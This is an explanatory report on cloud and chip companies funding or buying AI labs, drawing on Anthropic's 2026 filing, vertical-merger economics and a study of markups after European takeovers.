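# Cloud and Chip Companies Buying or Funding AI Labs: What Evidence on Vertical Mergers Can Tell Merger Review

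## What do cloud and chip companies get when they fund or buy an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable ones of their day. The best-known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Labs need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train models and run them for customers. They rent much of it from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Over the past few years, these cloud companies, along with Nvidia and other chip companies, have also become some of the labs' largest shareholders, and occasionally one of them buys an AI company outright.

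Competition authorities review mergers to stop the ones that would leave customers worse off. Most of the mergers they block would join two competitors. But in these deals the investor is the lab's supplier and usually has several other roles, so it helps to know who sells what to whom before asking whether the deal harms anyone.

### From the chip to the customer

The AI supply chain starts with chip designers. Nvidia and AMD design the graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI work, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. TSMC manufactures chips for many designers, and Micron makes memory. Cloud companies install this hardware in data centres and rent it out, and their largest customers sign contracts that last many years. AI labs use this capacity to train models and then to answer their own customers' requests.

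Some of those customers buy from the lab directly. Others use a cloud marketplace, a cloud company's service for selling businesses access to AI models, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The marketplace bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to the lab, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explained for Anthropic.

A vertical merger joins firms at different stages of one supply chain, such as a supplier and its customer. Economists call firms that supply an input upstream, and firms that use it or resell the result downstream. A cloud company is upstream of an AI lab when it rents compute to the lab, and downstream when it resells the lab's models. Cloud companies also compete with labs. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has a family of models called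 Nova. A deal between Anthropic and either company is therefore partly horizontal, meaning that it is between competitors.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its three big cloud partners, including Microsoft, are all at once "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", in a passage quoted in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia has fewer roles. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as an investor and, through the clouds that buy its GPUs, an indirect supplier, but Nvidia runs no sales channel for Claude and has no competing frontier model.

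A lab with several suppliers has some protection against any one of them. Anthropic runs its models on four makes of chip and sells the models on all three big clouds, and it says it manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If that is accurate, it can shift some work away from a supplier that treats it badly. It is harder to know from outside how much work it could shift, or how quickly.

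### Four kinds of deal

In a takeover, the buyer gains control of a company by purchasing a majority of its voting shares. Among the leading labs, the clearest case of outright ownership is xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, is also a takeover, though Hugging Face is not a frontier lab. SpaceX also rents out compute, including to Anthropic, a direct rival of xAI. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in early 2027.

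A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company, with or without voting rights. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought or added to minority stakes in Anthropic when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that they paid a total of about $26.0 billion for non-voting shares, at the same $83 a share that the public paid.

Other stakes are tied to a commitment to buy compute. In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and promised to invest up to $15 billion more. Zinner reported that Amazon will invest the additional money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. In the same month Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. When investments and compute purchases are linked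 like this, outsiders can't easily tell what price the lab is paying for the compute or the investor is paying for the shares.

The last kind is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a lab's technology and hires its key people, but the lab remains a separate legal entity with its existing owners. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, when it licensed Inflection's models and hired two of the founders and most of the staff. Microsoft did not buy the company, but little that a buyer would want was left in it.

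### What Anthropic's filing discloses

Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement required to sell shares to the American public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. It amended the filing in November and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The documents give the fullest public account so far of how a frontier lab and its suppliers depend on each other. Two widely circulated figures from them are correct: Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. A third, that 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, was correct for the first half of 2026, but a later figure has replaced it.

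Lichtenberg reported that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% at the time of listing. All of their shares are Class N. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic described these as equal to ordinary Class A shares except in voting and conversion. They carry no vote except where the law requires one, and they generally convert to voting shares when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore have a large claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no formal say, though these terms don't settle whether they have influence in other ways.

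Amazon's 14.6% stake also understates its economic interest. Amazon holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while it stays within a 12% ownership cap, which it can waive but chose not to waive for the listing. Since 14.6% is already above 12%, the cap presumably is either calculated on a different share base or applies only to converting notes. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its notes and preferred shares together at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026. It had paid about $18 billion for them.

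The spending commitments are just as large. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft from November 2026 to mid-2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes these figures from the amended filing of 2 November; the October version listed about $114.5 billion for Google. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the $895.4 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments Anthropic has signed.

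If Anthropic spends less than the minimum it promised Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. The cloud company is therefore owed the money whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and it can plan data centres around that commitment, but the contract can't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money to pay.

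If Amazon pays out the remaining $15 billion in full, it will have invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. More than two thirds of that minimum would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Amazon, at least, does not appear to be simply getting its own money back as rent.

Anthropic depends more on its cloud suppliers than they depend on it. The Amazon contract averages about $11 billion a year over its term, which Cape Fear Advisors put at 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. The equivalent figures were 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cloud division depends more on the relationship than the 1.5% suggests, since Sean calculated that the same contract makes up about 19% of the division's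 backlog of signed business.

### The toll on sales

Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gave 48% for the first half of 2026, based on the October filing. The share for the first nine months was 44%, according to the November documents. Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so marketplaces must have brought in only about 40% of third-quarter sales. Sales through the clouds were still growing fast, but Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but the drop doesn't fit the view that Anthropic is becoming ever more dependent on its resellers.

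How much the cloud companies keep is less clear. In *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙 cited a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of marketplace sales in 2025, or about $351 million. Lichtenberg cited a Bloomberg report that fees to these channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales in that half were about $7.8 billion, so the increase alone would be about 35 cents on the dollar. Either the cloud companies' share has risen steeply or the $2.7 billion includes other payments, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

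A cloud company that resells a lab's models also learns about the lab's business. Anthropic warned that its marketplace arrangements give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". This information has some value to a cloud company that sells its own models, though no one can put a figure on it.

### What the chip companies get

Chip companies mostly get demand for their hardware, as they have no marketplace and collect no fee on Claude. Some will lend the lab the money to pay for the hardware. Broadcom, which designs chips and leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the terms. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting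 it. Anthropic can use this credit only for Broadcom's equipment.

Google, which designs chips and runs a cloud, has a similar but looser arrangement with Anthropic. Under a March 2026 agreement, it bought about $10 billion of preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion in further financing. Anthropic's access to that financing depends on its revenue and on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties. The offer shrinks by up to $10 billion because Google bought shares in the November placement.

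### Who holds what

No comparable filing exists for OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. The best available figures are March 2026 estimates by the commentator Siegler (2026) in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. Siegler based them on funding rounds and investors' disclosures, and warned that they weren't perfect. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Siegler estimated that new investors had since diluted that stake to about 23%.

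| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Own models or lab | Source for stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23% (estimate, March 2026) | About 1.3% (estimate, March 2026); bought more in November 2026 | Yes | Siegler; Anthropic |
| Amazon | About 2%, or 6% if it invests all of a planned $50bn (estimate, March 2026) | 14.6%, non-voting (19 November 2026) | Nova | Siegler; Lichtenberg |
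| Google | None listed | 13.4%, non-voting (19 November 2026) | Gemini | Lichtenberg |
| Nvidia | About 4% (estimate, March 2026) | About 2.6% (estimate, March 2026); bought more in November 2026 | No frontier rival | Siegler; Anthropic |
| SpaceX | None listed | None listed | Owns xAI (June 2026) | Axios |

The November purchases can't have changed the Microsoft and Nvidia rows much. Google bought about $10 billion of the $26 billion placement, which left the other six buyers with roughly 1.5% of Anthropic between them.

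Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. Siegler interpreted the stakes as hedges that let big technology companies profit if someone else's models beat their own. The compute contracts also overlap. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud and about $300 billion to Oracle's, and that Amazon's contracts with the two labs totaled $248 billion. OpenAI's figures are less certain than Anthropic's because the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are not public.

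### Cheaper AI, or fewer rivals?

Deals like these could lower prices for the people and businesses that use AI, exclude rivals, or do both. Prices could fall because a supplier and a customer that share profits have less reason to each add a full margin to the final price, a problem that economists call double marginalisation. Rivals could be excluded, which economists call foreclosure, if a cloud company with money in one lab gave that lab's rivals less compute, or offered it later or on worse terms. A lab might also stop buying from clouds that compete with its shareholder. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Companies list risks very broadly in a prospectus, so this is poor evidence that any cloud company has put other customers first, but it shows that the lab's management takes the possibility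 seriously enough to disclose it.

Most of the evidence on the effects of vertical mergers comes from other industries. One study of European manufacturing found that firms had slightly lower markups (price divided by the cost of making one more unit) after a customer or supplier took them over. The study could not measure whether rivals lost access to supplies or customers. It also examined takeovers, whereas Amazon has a 14.6% non-voting stake in Anthropic and a ten-year contract with it.

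## Why can a vertical merger lower prices or shut out rivals?

A vertical merger can both lower prices and shut out rivals because the merged company considers the profits of both the supplier and the customer. Which effect is stronger depends on margins, where buyers go when a rival's product gets worse, and who has more bargaining power.

### Two margins or one

The standard account of the price cut goes back to a 1950 article by the economist Joseph Spengler. *The ups and downs of vertical merger control*, the economics consultancy Oxera's report of a 2022 meeting of academic economists, cites the article. Suppose that a single supplier makes an input at a cost of 20 a unit and sells it to a single downstream firm, which turns each unit into one unit of a final product at no further cost. Demand for the product is Q = 100 − P, so buyers take 30 units at a price of 70.

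If the downstream firm pays w for each unit of input, its profit is (P − w)(100 − P). This is largest when P is halfway between w and 100, so the firm charges (100 + w)/2 and sells (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the supplier expects a profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is largest when w is halfway between 20 and 100, so it charges 60. The downstream firm then charges 80 and sells 20 units.

A joint firm's profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), does not depend on any internal price. The firm maximises this profit by charging 60 and selling 40 units.

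| | Two separate firms | One joint firm |
|---|---|---|
| Input price | 60 | None |
| Final price | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | 800 | – |
| Downstream firm's profit | 400 | – |
| Total profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 200 | 800 |

Consumer surplus is the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. With this demand curve, it is half the number of units times the difference between 100 and the price. It quadruples after the merger, and the firms also earn more. When the separate downstream firm considers a price cut, it counts its own margin of 20 on each extra sale but ignores the 40 that the supplier would earn, while the merged firm counts all 60. The merged firm is still a monopolist, and consumer surplus would be 3,200 if the product sold at its cost of 20.

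In 2021 a majority of the US Federal Trade Commission dismissed this reasoning as applying only when one single-product monopoly buys another. Oxera found that hard to justify economically. Some market power at each level is enough to produce two margins, although the gain from removing one may be larger when both firms are monopolists.

### When the gain disappears

The two firms could get the same result without merging if they changed their contract. If the supplier charged its cost of 20 a unit plus a fixed fee, the downstream firm would set a final price of 60 and earn 1,600 before paying the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both firms at least as well off as before, and consumers would get the lower price.

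Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, argued that firms don't always need to merge to remove a double margin. They also pointed out that vertical integration can cut costs in other ways, for instance by encouraging investments useful to only one trading partner. Oxera replied that contracts can't cover things such as trust and reliability, and that real firms often sign contracts that leave both margins in place. The evidence varies by industry. A study of yoghurt ruled out double margins between manufacturers and supermarkets, while a study of cinemas found that those owned by film distributors charged lower prices.

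A customer with strong bargaining power can also remove the double margin, at least if it knows the supplier's costs. In the example, it would insist on paying 20 and then charge 60.

There is also nothing to gain if the merged firm would not have bought from its new partner anyway. Economists call this a diagonal merger. Zenger (2020), in *Analyzing Vertical Mergers*, gave the example of Deutsche Börse's attempt to merge with the London Stock Exchange Group, which would have given it a clearing house that competing exchanges depended on. Deutsche Börse already had its own clearing business, so the deal offered no saving on that input, but it would have let the merged firm raise its competitors' costs. The European Commission blocked the merger.

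The gain is also small if nearly every potential customer already uses the input. When Telia, a television distributor, bought Sweden's leading commercial channel, nearly all customers of such distributors already received the channel. A lower price from Telia would mostly have moved viewers from one distributor to another, which would have earned the channel little.

If a contract has already removed the double margin between two firms, a merger between them can still raise rivals' costs. Wieland, a copper products company, already received input at cost from a joint venture with Aurubis before it tried to buy Aurubis's business, while outside customers paid on different terms. The Commission found that the takeover would allow Wieland to raise those customers' prices without lowering its own input costs, and prohibited the deal. According to Oxera, no vertical merger had by then won European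 clearance on the ground that removing double margins outweighed the harm from raising rivals' costs.

### When refusing a rival pays

Some sceptics doubt that vertical mergers lead to foreclosure. In *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2018), Salop summarised the American jurist Robert Bork's argument that a supply chain contains only a "single monopoly profit". On this view, if a supplier can already collect that profit through the price of its input, it gains nothing by buying one customer and excluding the others.

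Simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Let u be the supplier's margin on each unit of input and m the downstream firm's margin on each final sale. Suppose the merged firm stops supplying a competitor that used one unit of input per sale and can't buy the input elsewhere. The merged firm loses u on every unit the competitor would have bought. But a share d of the competitor's lost sales moves to the merged firm's own downstream business. This share is the diversion ratio, and each of these sales earns u + m. Refusal pays if

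d(u + m) > u, or equivalently d > u/(u + m).

With the margins from the earlier example, u = 40 and m = 20, the diversion ratio must exceed two thirds. If m is zero, it must exceed one, which is impossible. This is Bork's case, in which there is no downstream profit left to capture. A supplier with no downstream business is in the same position, since at best every lost sale moves to another of its customers.

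Refusing to supply a competitor is less attractive if the competitor can buy the input elsewhere, because the merged firm loses all its input sales to the competitor while the competitor keeps some of its buyers. The share of buyers who leave the competitor is called the departure rate. If that rate is 80% and three quarters of those who leave go to the merged firm, the merged firm captures 60% of the competitor's sales, which is below the two-thirds threshold.

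The supplier's margin is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. If u were only 5, the threshold would fall to 20%, and refusing to supply the rival would look attractive. But a supplier with a thin margin probably has competitors of its own, so fewer of the rival's buyers would leave. Zenger noted that merging firms sometimes tell the Commission that a high supplier margin makes foreclosure unlikely. A high margin means the supplier gives up more profit on each lost sale, but it also suggests that its customers lack good alternatives.

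The formula also assumes that prices stay fixed. If the merged firm cut its own final price to 60 after the merger, as in the first example, it would earn only 40 on each sale it captured. Refusal would then cost 40 and bring back d times 40, so it would lose money at any diversion ratio below one. Removing the double margin can therefore weaken the incentive to foreclose. Economists call this kind of calculation vertical arithmetic, and Zenger considered it useful mainly for screening out implausible cases.

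### Ability, incentive and effect

Authorities use a wider, three-part test, and a foreclosure case must satisfy every part. The European Commission kept this test in its draft merger guidelines of April 2026, which the business group ERT (2026) reproduced with its own proposed edits. The Commission adopted final guidelines in December, which apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

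- Ability: can the merged firm hurt its rivals? It needs market power over something they depend on. They may be able to switch suppliers, redesign their product or help a new supplier enter.
- Incentive: would hurting them be profitable? The refusal formula belongs here, along with internal documents and the firm's past behaviour.
- Effect: would competition suffer, and not only a competitor? If several strong rivals don't need the input, customers may barely notice that one of them has lost it.

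The merged firm may have promised in a contract to keep supplying its rivals. Under the draft, the Commission is unlikely to rely heavily on such promises, because contracts expire and firms can renegotiate them. An effective contract would have to cover every practical way the merged firm could harm the rival. The rival would have to be able to detect and prove a breach, and a court would have to be able to fix the problem in time. ERT objected that real contracts are less temporary and harder to renegotiate than the draft assumes.

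The draft also covers cases in which foreclosure loses money at first. A merged firm might accept that loss to keep a rival from reaching the scale it needs or to discourage it from investing. This makes sense where size brings lasting advantages, but the incentive is much harder to check because current margins and diversion ratios can no longer show whether it exists. The Associazione Antitrust Italiana's *Response to the Commission’s Public Consultation on the Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) warned that a plausible mechanism for foreclosure should not be enough without robust evidence that it would harm competition.

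### Harm without a refusal

A merged firm will often earn more by raising the price it charges a rival than by refusing to supply it. This is partial foreclosure, which also includes slower delivery, lower quality or worse technical support. Suppose d is one half, so that refusing to supply is unprofitable. A separate supplier has already set its price where any further increase would lose it as much as it gained. After the merger, each sale the rival loses also brings the merged firm d × m in downstream profit, which is 10 in this example, assuming its new partner already used the input. This has the same effect as adding 10 per unit to the cost of supplying the rival, and a supplier whose costs rise usually raises its price.

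After a merger, the supplier can charge a rival more only if competition isn't already holding its price down. *Response to the European Commission's Targeted Consultation on Revising its Merger Guidelines* (Kadner-Graziano and Moresi, 2025) proposes a test for this. It multiplies the supplier's margin by the share of an input price rise that the rival passes on to its own customers. If the result is smaller than the rival's margin, competition is already holding the supplier's price down. For example, if the supplier earns $10 a unit, the rival earns $60 and the rival passes on half of any increase, the result is $5, which is less than $60, so the supplier can't charge the rival more. In Spengler's example, where the supplier has no competitors, the two figures are equal, since half of the supplier's margin of 40 is the same as the downstream margin of 20. The test doesn't work where firms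 bargain over prices or use fixed fees, which rules out many large business contracts.

When prices are negotiated, economists look at what happens if the talks fail. With the same margins and d still at one half, a separate supplier loses 40 on each unit the rival would have bought but gets back 20, because half of the sales move to another firm that uses its input. Failure therefore costs it 20 per unit. After a merger with that other firm, the supplier also collects the downstream margin on those sales, so failure costs it only 10. It can then hold out for a higher price, and the rival may pay more even though its supply is never cut off. In the Telia case, the Commission could draw on internal estimates of how many customers would leave a distributor that lost the channels. It predicted significant price increases and approved the deal only with commitments on access.

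A vertical merger can also harm competition by giving a company its rivals' confidential information. A supplier may know how much its customers plan to buy, what they can afford to pay or when they will launch a product. If it merges with one of their competitors, that competitor could use the information to copy a product or to cut its prices no more than it has to. Customers who expect this may tell the supplier less, even if sharing more would get them better service. The Commission's 2008 guidelines already mentioned the problem, and the 2026 draft made it a separate theory of harm, meaning an explanation of how a merger would damage competition. The formulas for refusal and price rises don't account for this harm.

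A merger can also make the merged firm compete less hard. If a downstream firm buys its rival's supplier, it earns money whenever the rival sells something, so it gains less from taking the rival's customers. The economist Yongmin Chen identified this effect in 2001, and Kadner-Graziano and Moresi call it the stakeholder effect. In one of their examples, the supplier earns $20 on each unit it sells to its new partner, and half of the sales that the partner wins come from the rival. Each extra sale by the partner therefore earns the supplier $20 but loses it, on average, half of what it earns on a unit sold to the rival. If input prices stay the same, the merged firm competes harder when the supplier earns less than $40 on each unit sold to the rival, and less hard when it earns more.

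This effect doesn't require the power to foreclose. It also benefits the rival, because it faces less aggressive competition, so an authority that relies on rivals' complaints could miss it. A diagonal merger has no double margin to remove, so softer competition would raise prices unless the merger brought some other saving.

These effects also influence each other. Kadner-Graziano and Moresi worked through two mergers, each with an input price of $50 and a final price of $100. In the first, the supplier and its partner each had a 60% margin, and if the partner raised its price, 80% of its lost sales would go to rivals that used the same input. A simple index showed slight pressure on the merged firm to cut its own price, but once the calculation accounted for how prices affect one another, the index indicated increases in all of them. In the second merger, the supplier's margin was 80%,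 the partner's was 20%, and only 40% of the partner's lost sales would go to those rivals. The index then indicated cuts in all prices. An authority would need fairly good data on margins and switching to tell which of these mergers it was reviewing.

### When the buyer drops a cheaper supplier

In all of these cases, the merged firm's rivals are downstream. Customer foreclosure instead affects rival suppliers. The merged firm stops buying from them, or buys less, and uses its own input. It keeps the margin it used to pay them, but its own input may be more expensive or worse. Suppliers that lose a large customer may then produce too little to keep their costs down.

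Choné, Linnemer and Vergé (2023) showed in *Double marginalization, market foreclosure, and vertical integration* that removing a double margin can itself lead a merged firm to shut out rivals. In their model, a buyer chooses one of several suppliers and then negotiates the price and quantity. Each supplier knows its own costs but the buyer doesn't, so a low-cost supplier can profit by pretending its costs are high. A buyer with all the bargaining power reduces the gain from pretending by ordering less than the amount that would maximise the two firms' joint profit. The final price is therefore above the monopoly price, as in Spengler's example, even though the firms are free to use fixed fees.

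As noted earlier, a powerful buyer can remove the double margin if it knows the supplier's costs, but if those costs are hidden, using its bargaining power creates a double margin. In the model, this distortion shrinks as the supplier gains bargaining power and disappears when the negotiation gives both firms' profits equal weight.

After a vertical merger, the buyer no longer has to worry that its own supplier is hiding information, and it keeps that supplier's profit. It therefore buys in-house more often, sometimes even when an independent supplier has lower costs. Whether this hurts consumers depends on who had the bargaining power before the merger.

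In a scaled-up version of the paper's two-supplier example, final demand is Q = 300 − P, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the independent supplier's cost is 40 and the acquired supplier's is 60, the buyer would have chosen the independent supplier before the merger. After the merger, it buys in-house and charges 180.

If the buyer had all the bargaining power before the merger, it would have ordered as if the independent supplier's cost were 80, and the final price would have been 190. The merger lowers the price to 180, even though the cheaper supplier loses the sale. If bargaining power was balanced, there was no double margin and the price was 170, so the merger raises it to 180. The merged firm still prefers its own supplier because it keeps all of the profit instead of sharing it with the cheaper outsider.

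Choné and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Excluding independent suppliers never harms consumers if those suppliers have no bargaining power, but it does in at least some cases if they have some. And if all suppliers draw their costs from the same distribution and there was no double margin before the merger, consumers lose whenever the merger excludes an independent supplier. They thought it more realistic that suppliers have some power. But the buyer in their main model has no downstream competitors, so the results don't cover a merged firm that raises its rivals' costs.

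In the balanced case, the final price rises by 10, but the markup over the cost of production falls from 4.25 to 3 because the merged firm has switched to a more expensive source. A vertical merger can therefore lower the markup while raising the price and excluding a more efficient supplier, which matters for anyone who uses markups to measure the effects of mergers.

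## What did the study of European takeovers find, and what did it leave out?

Economists still use markups to study mergers because they can estimate them for thousands of firms from published accounts. Bellucci and Rungi (2024), in *Procompetitive effects of vertical takeovers. Evidence from the European Union*, used them to study European manufacturers after takeovers. In the May 2025 version, they found that a vertical takeover lowered the target's markup by 0.7% on average and raised its sales by 2.9%. They concluded that buyers and suppliers were removing double margins. But the fall in markups is small and depends on several choices of method. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that anyone outside the merged company paid less.

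### The firms and the takeovers

Bellucci and Rungi took their data from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts and shareholdings. Their sample has 579,354 manufacturers active in the EU between 2007 and 2021, counting the UK as a member throughout. They counted a takeover whenever a new corporate shareholder gained a majority of a firm's votes, directly or through other companies. After dropping firms that changed hands more than once, they had 4,482 takeovers.

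The average target had 118 employees, compared with 41 at other firms, and nearly four times their sales. But it accounted for only about 0.3% of sales in its sector and country. Its markup was 1.54, slightly below the 1.65 of other firms.

Orbis doesn't record who sells what to whom, so the authors inferred supply links from American input-output tables, which show how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of output. A takeover counted as vertical if the link between the two firms' industries was stronger than the sample median, and as horizontal if both firms were in the same broad industry. This gave 1,955 vertical takeovers, 954 horizontal ones, and 1,573 that were neither. The target was upstream of its buyer in about 57% of the vertical takeovers and downstream in the rest.

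This classification is based on the two firms' industries, not on whether they trade with each other. If a machinery company buys a steel maker, the takeover probably counts as vertical even if the two have never traded. European supply chains may also differ from American ones. Both problems would put some takeovers in the wrong group, which would usually make a real effect harder to detect.

### Getting a markup out of company accounts

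Companies don't report their marginal cost, so Bellucci and Rungi estimated it with a method that the economists Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski published in 2012.

Suppose that a firm can freely adjust how much material it buys and has no influence over the price of materials, w. Let M be the amount of material it uses, Q its output, P its selling price and c its marginal cost. A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible buys materials up to the point where

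w = c × (extra output from one more unit of materials).

Multiplying both sides by M/Q turns the right-hand side into c × θ. Here θ is the output elasticity of materials, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of them. Rearranging gives

markup = P/c = θ ÷ (wM/PQ).

The last term, the share of sales revenue that the firm spends on materials, comes from its accounts. In food manufacturing, the average estimate of θ was about 0.65. A food company that spent 65% of its revenue on materials would have a markup of 1, meaning that it sold at marginal cost. If it spent 40%, its markup would be about 1.63. In the formula, a rise in the share from 40% to about 40.3% lowers that markup by 0.7%.

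Estimating θ is difficult because economists need to know how output responds to inputs, but accounts give sales in money, not units. Bellucci and Rungi converted sales into quantities with price indices for whole industries, so a firm that cuts its price below its competitors' appears to have produced less than it did. Other economists have criticised markup estimates for this reason. Bellucci and Rungi replied by citing a 2022 result by Grassi and colleagues, who showed that markups estimated from revenue differ from true markups only by a constant. If so, the method can detect a change in markups even if it gets their level wrong.

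### Comparing targets with similar firms

Buyers may prefer targets whose markups were going to change anyway. Bellucci and Rungi tried to separate the effect of the takeover from that of this preference with a staggered difference-in-differences method that Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021.

The method sorts targets by year of takeover. For each group and each later year, it measures how much the targets' markups have changed since the year before the takeover. It then subtracts the change over the same period among firms that nobody has taken over yet:

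effect = (change among targets) − (weighted change among comparison firms).

If targets' markups fell by 2% between 2010 and 2014 and those of comparison firms fell by 1.3%, the estimated effect would be −0.7%. The overall result is an average over all years and groups, with more weight on larger groups.

Comparison firms get more weight if they resemble the targets in size, age, industry, productivity and capital intensity (fixed assets per employee). If p is a firm's estimated probability of becoming a target, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). A firm with a 10% chance counts about 11 times as much as one with a 1% chance. The method also uses each target's characteristics to predict how its markup would have changed without the takeover. The estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are right.

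Older difference-in-differences methods can compare newly acquired firms with firms that changed owners years earlier, which gives misleading results if a takeover's effect builds up slowly. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids this comparison.

The study's takeover dates are imprecise because its ownership data come from releases in 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017. A takeover that first appears in the 2013 release may have happened in 2011 or 2012. Some of the years the study treats as "before" a takeover may therefore come after it, which could hide part of any effect.

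### What changed after a takeover

The table gives the estimated percentage change in each outcome, with its standard error in parentheses. The standard error measures how much chance could have moved the estimate. As a rule of thumb, if an estimate is smaller in size than twice its standard error, the true change could easily be zero.

| Outcome for the target | Vertical takeovers | Horizontal takeovers | All takeovers |
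|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | −0.7 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) | −0.2 (0.2) |
| Market share | +2.5 (1.2) | +2.0 (1.9) | +1.3 (0.8) |
| Sales | +2.9 (0.9) | +2.6 (1.4) | +2.1 (0.6) |
| Variable costs | +3.2 (1.0) | +3.4 (1.6) | +2.6 (0.7) |
| Productivity | +0.3 (0.8) | +0.7 (0.8) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| Return on investment | +2.3 (1.2) | +1.0 (2.7) | +1.1 (1.0) |
| Capital intensity | −7.2 (1.8) | −2.8 (2.9) | −5.1 (1.3) |
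| Liquidity ratio | −10.8 (2.5) | −12.1 (2.3) | −7.0 (1.2) |
| Solvency ratio | −11.0 (2.4) | +1.4 (3.2) | −8.7 (1.6) |

These are percentages of the original value, so a 2.5% rise takes a market share from 0.3% to just under 0.31%. If a product costs 100 to make and carries the average target's markup, its price would fall from 154 to about 153, assuming its cost stayed the same.

After a vertical takeover, the typical target sold a little more, at a slightly lower markup and with fewer fixed assets per employee, but its productivity showed no clear gain. Its finances weakened, perhaps because targets often have to help pay for their own purchase. Bellucci and Rungi argued that lower markups together with higher sales are expected when a merger removes a double margin.

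The study also compared vertical takeovers with horizontal ones. The estimated effect on markups was statistically distinguishable from zero for vertical takeovers but not for horizontal ones. However, the two estimates differ by 0.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, so the results don't establish that the two kinds of takeover affect markups differently.

The fall in markups grew over time, to almost 4% a year for the targets with the longest follow-up, which are the firms in the 2009 ownership release. That release has only 381 takeovers of all kinds, of which about 170 would be vertical if the proportion was the same as in the full sample. A result from so few firms, all bought around the time of the financial crisis, is a weak basis for predicting what happens a decade after other takeovers.

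The fall was also concentrated among targets whose new parent already had at least six subsidiaries. The study presents this as further evidence that double margins disappeared, since a larger group has more affiliates that can trade with the target. But a larger group also has more ways to move profit between subsidiaries, so the pattern fits other explanations too.

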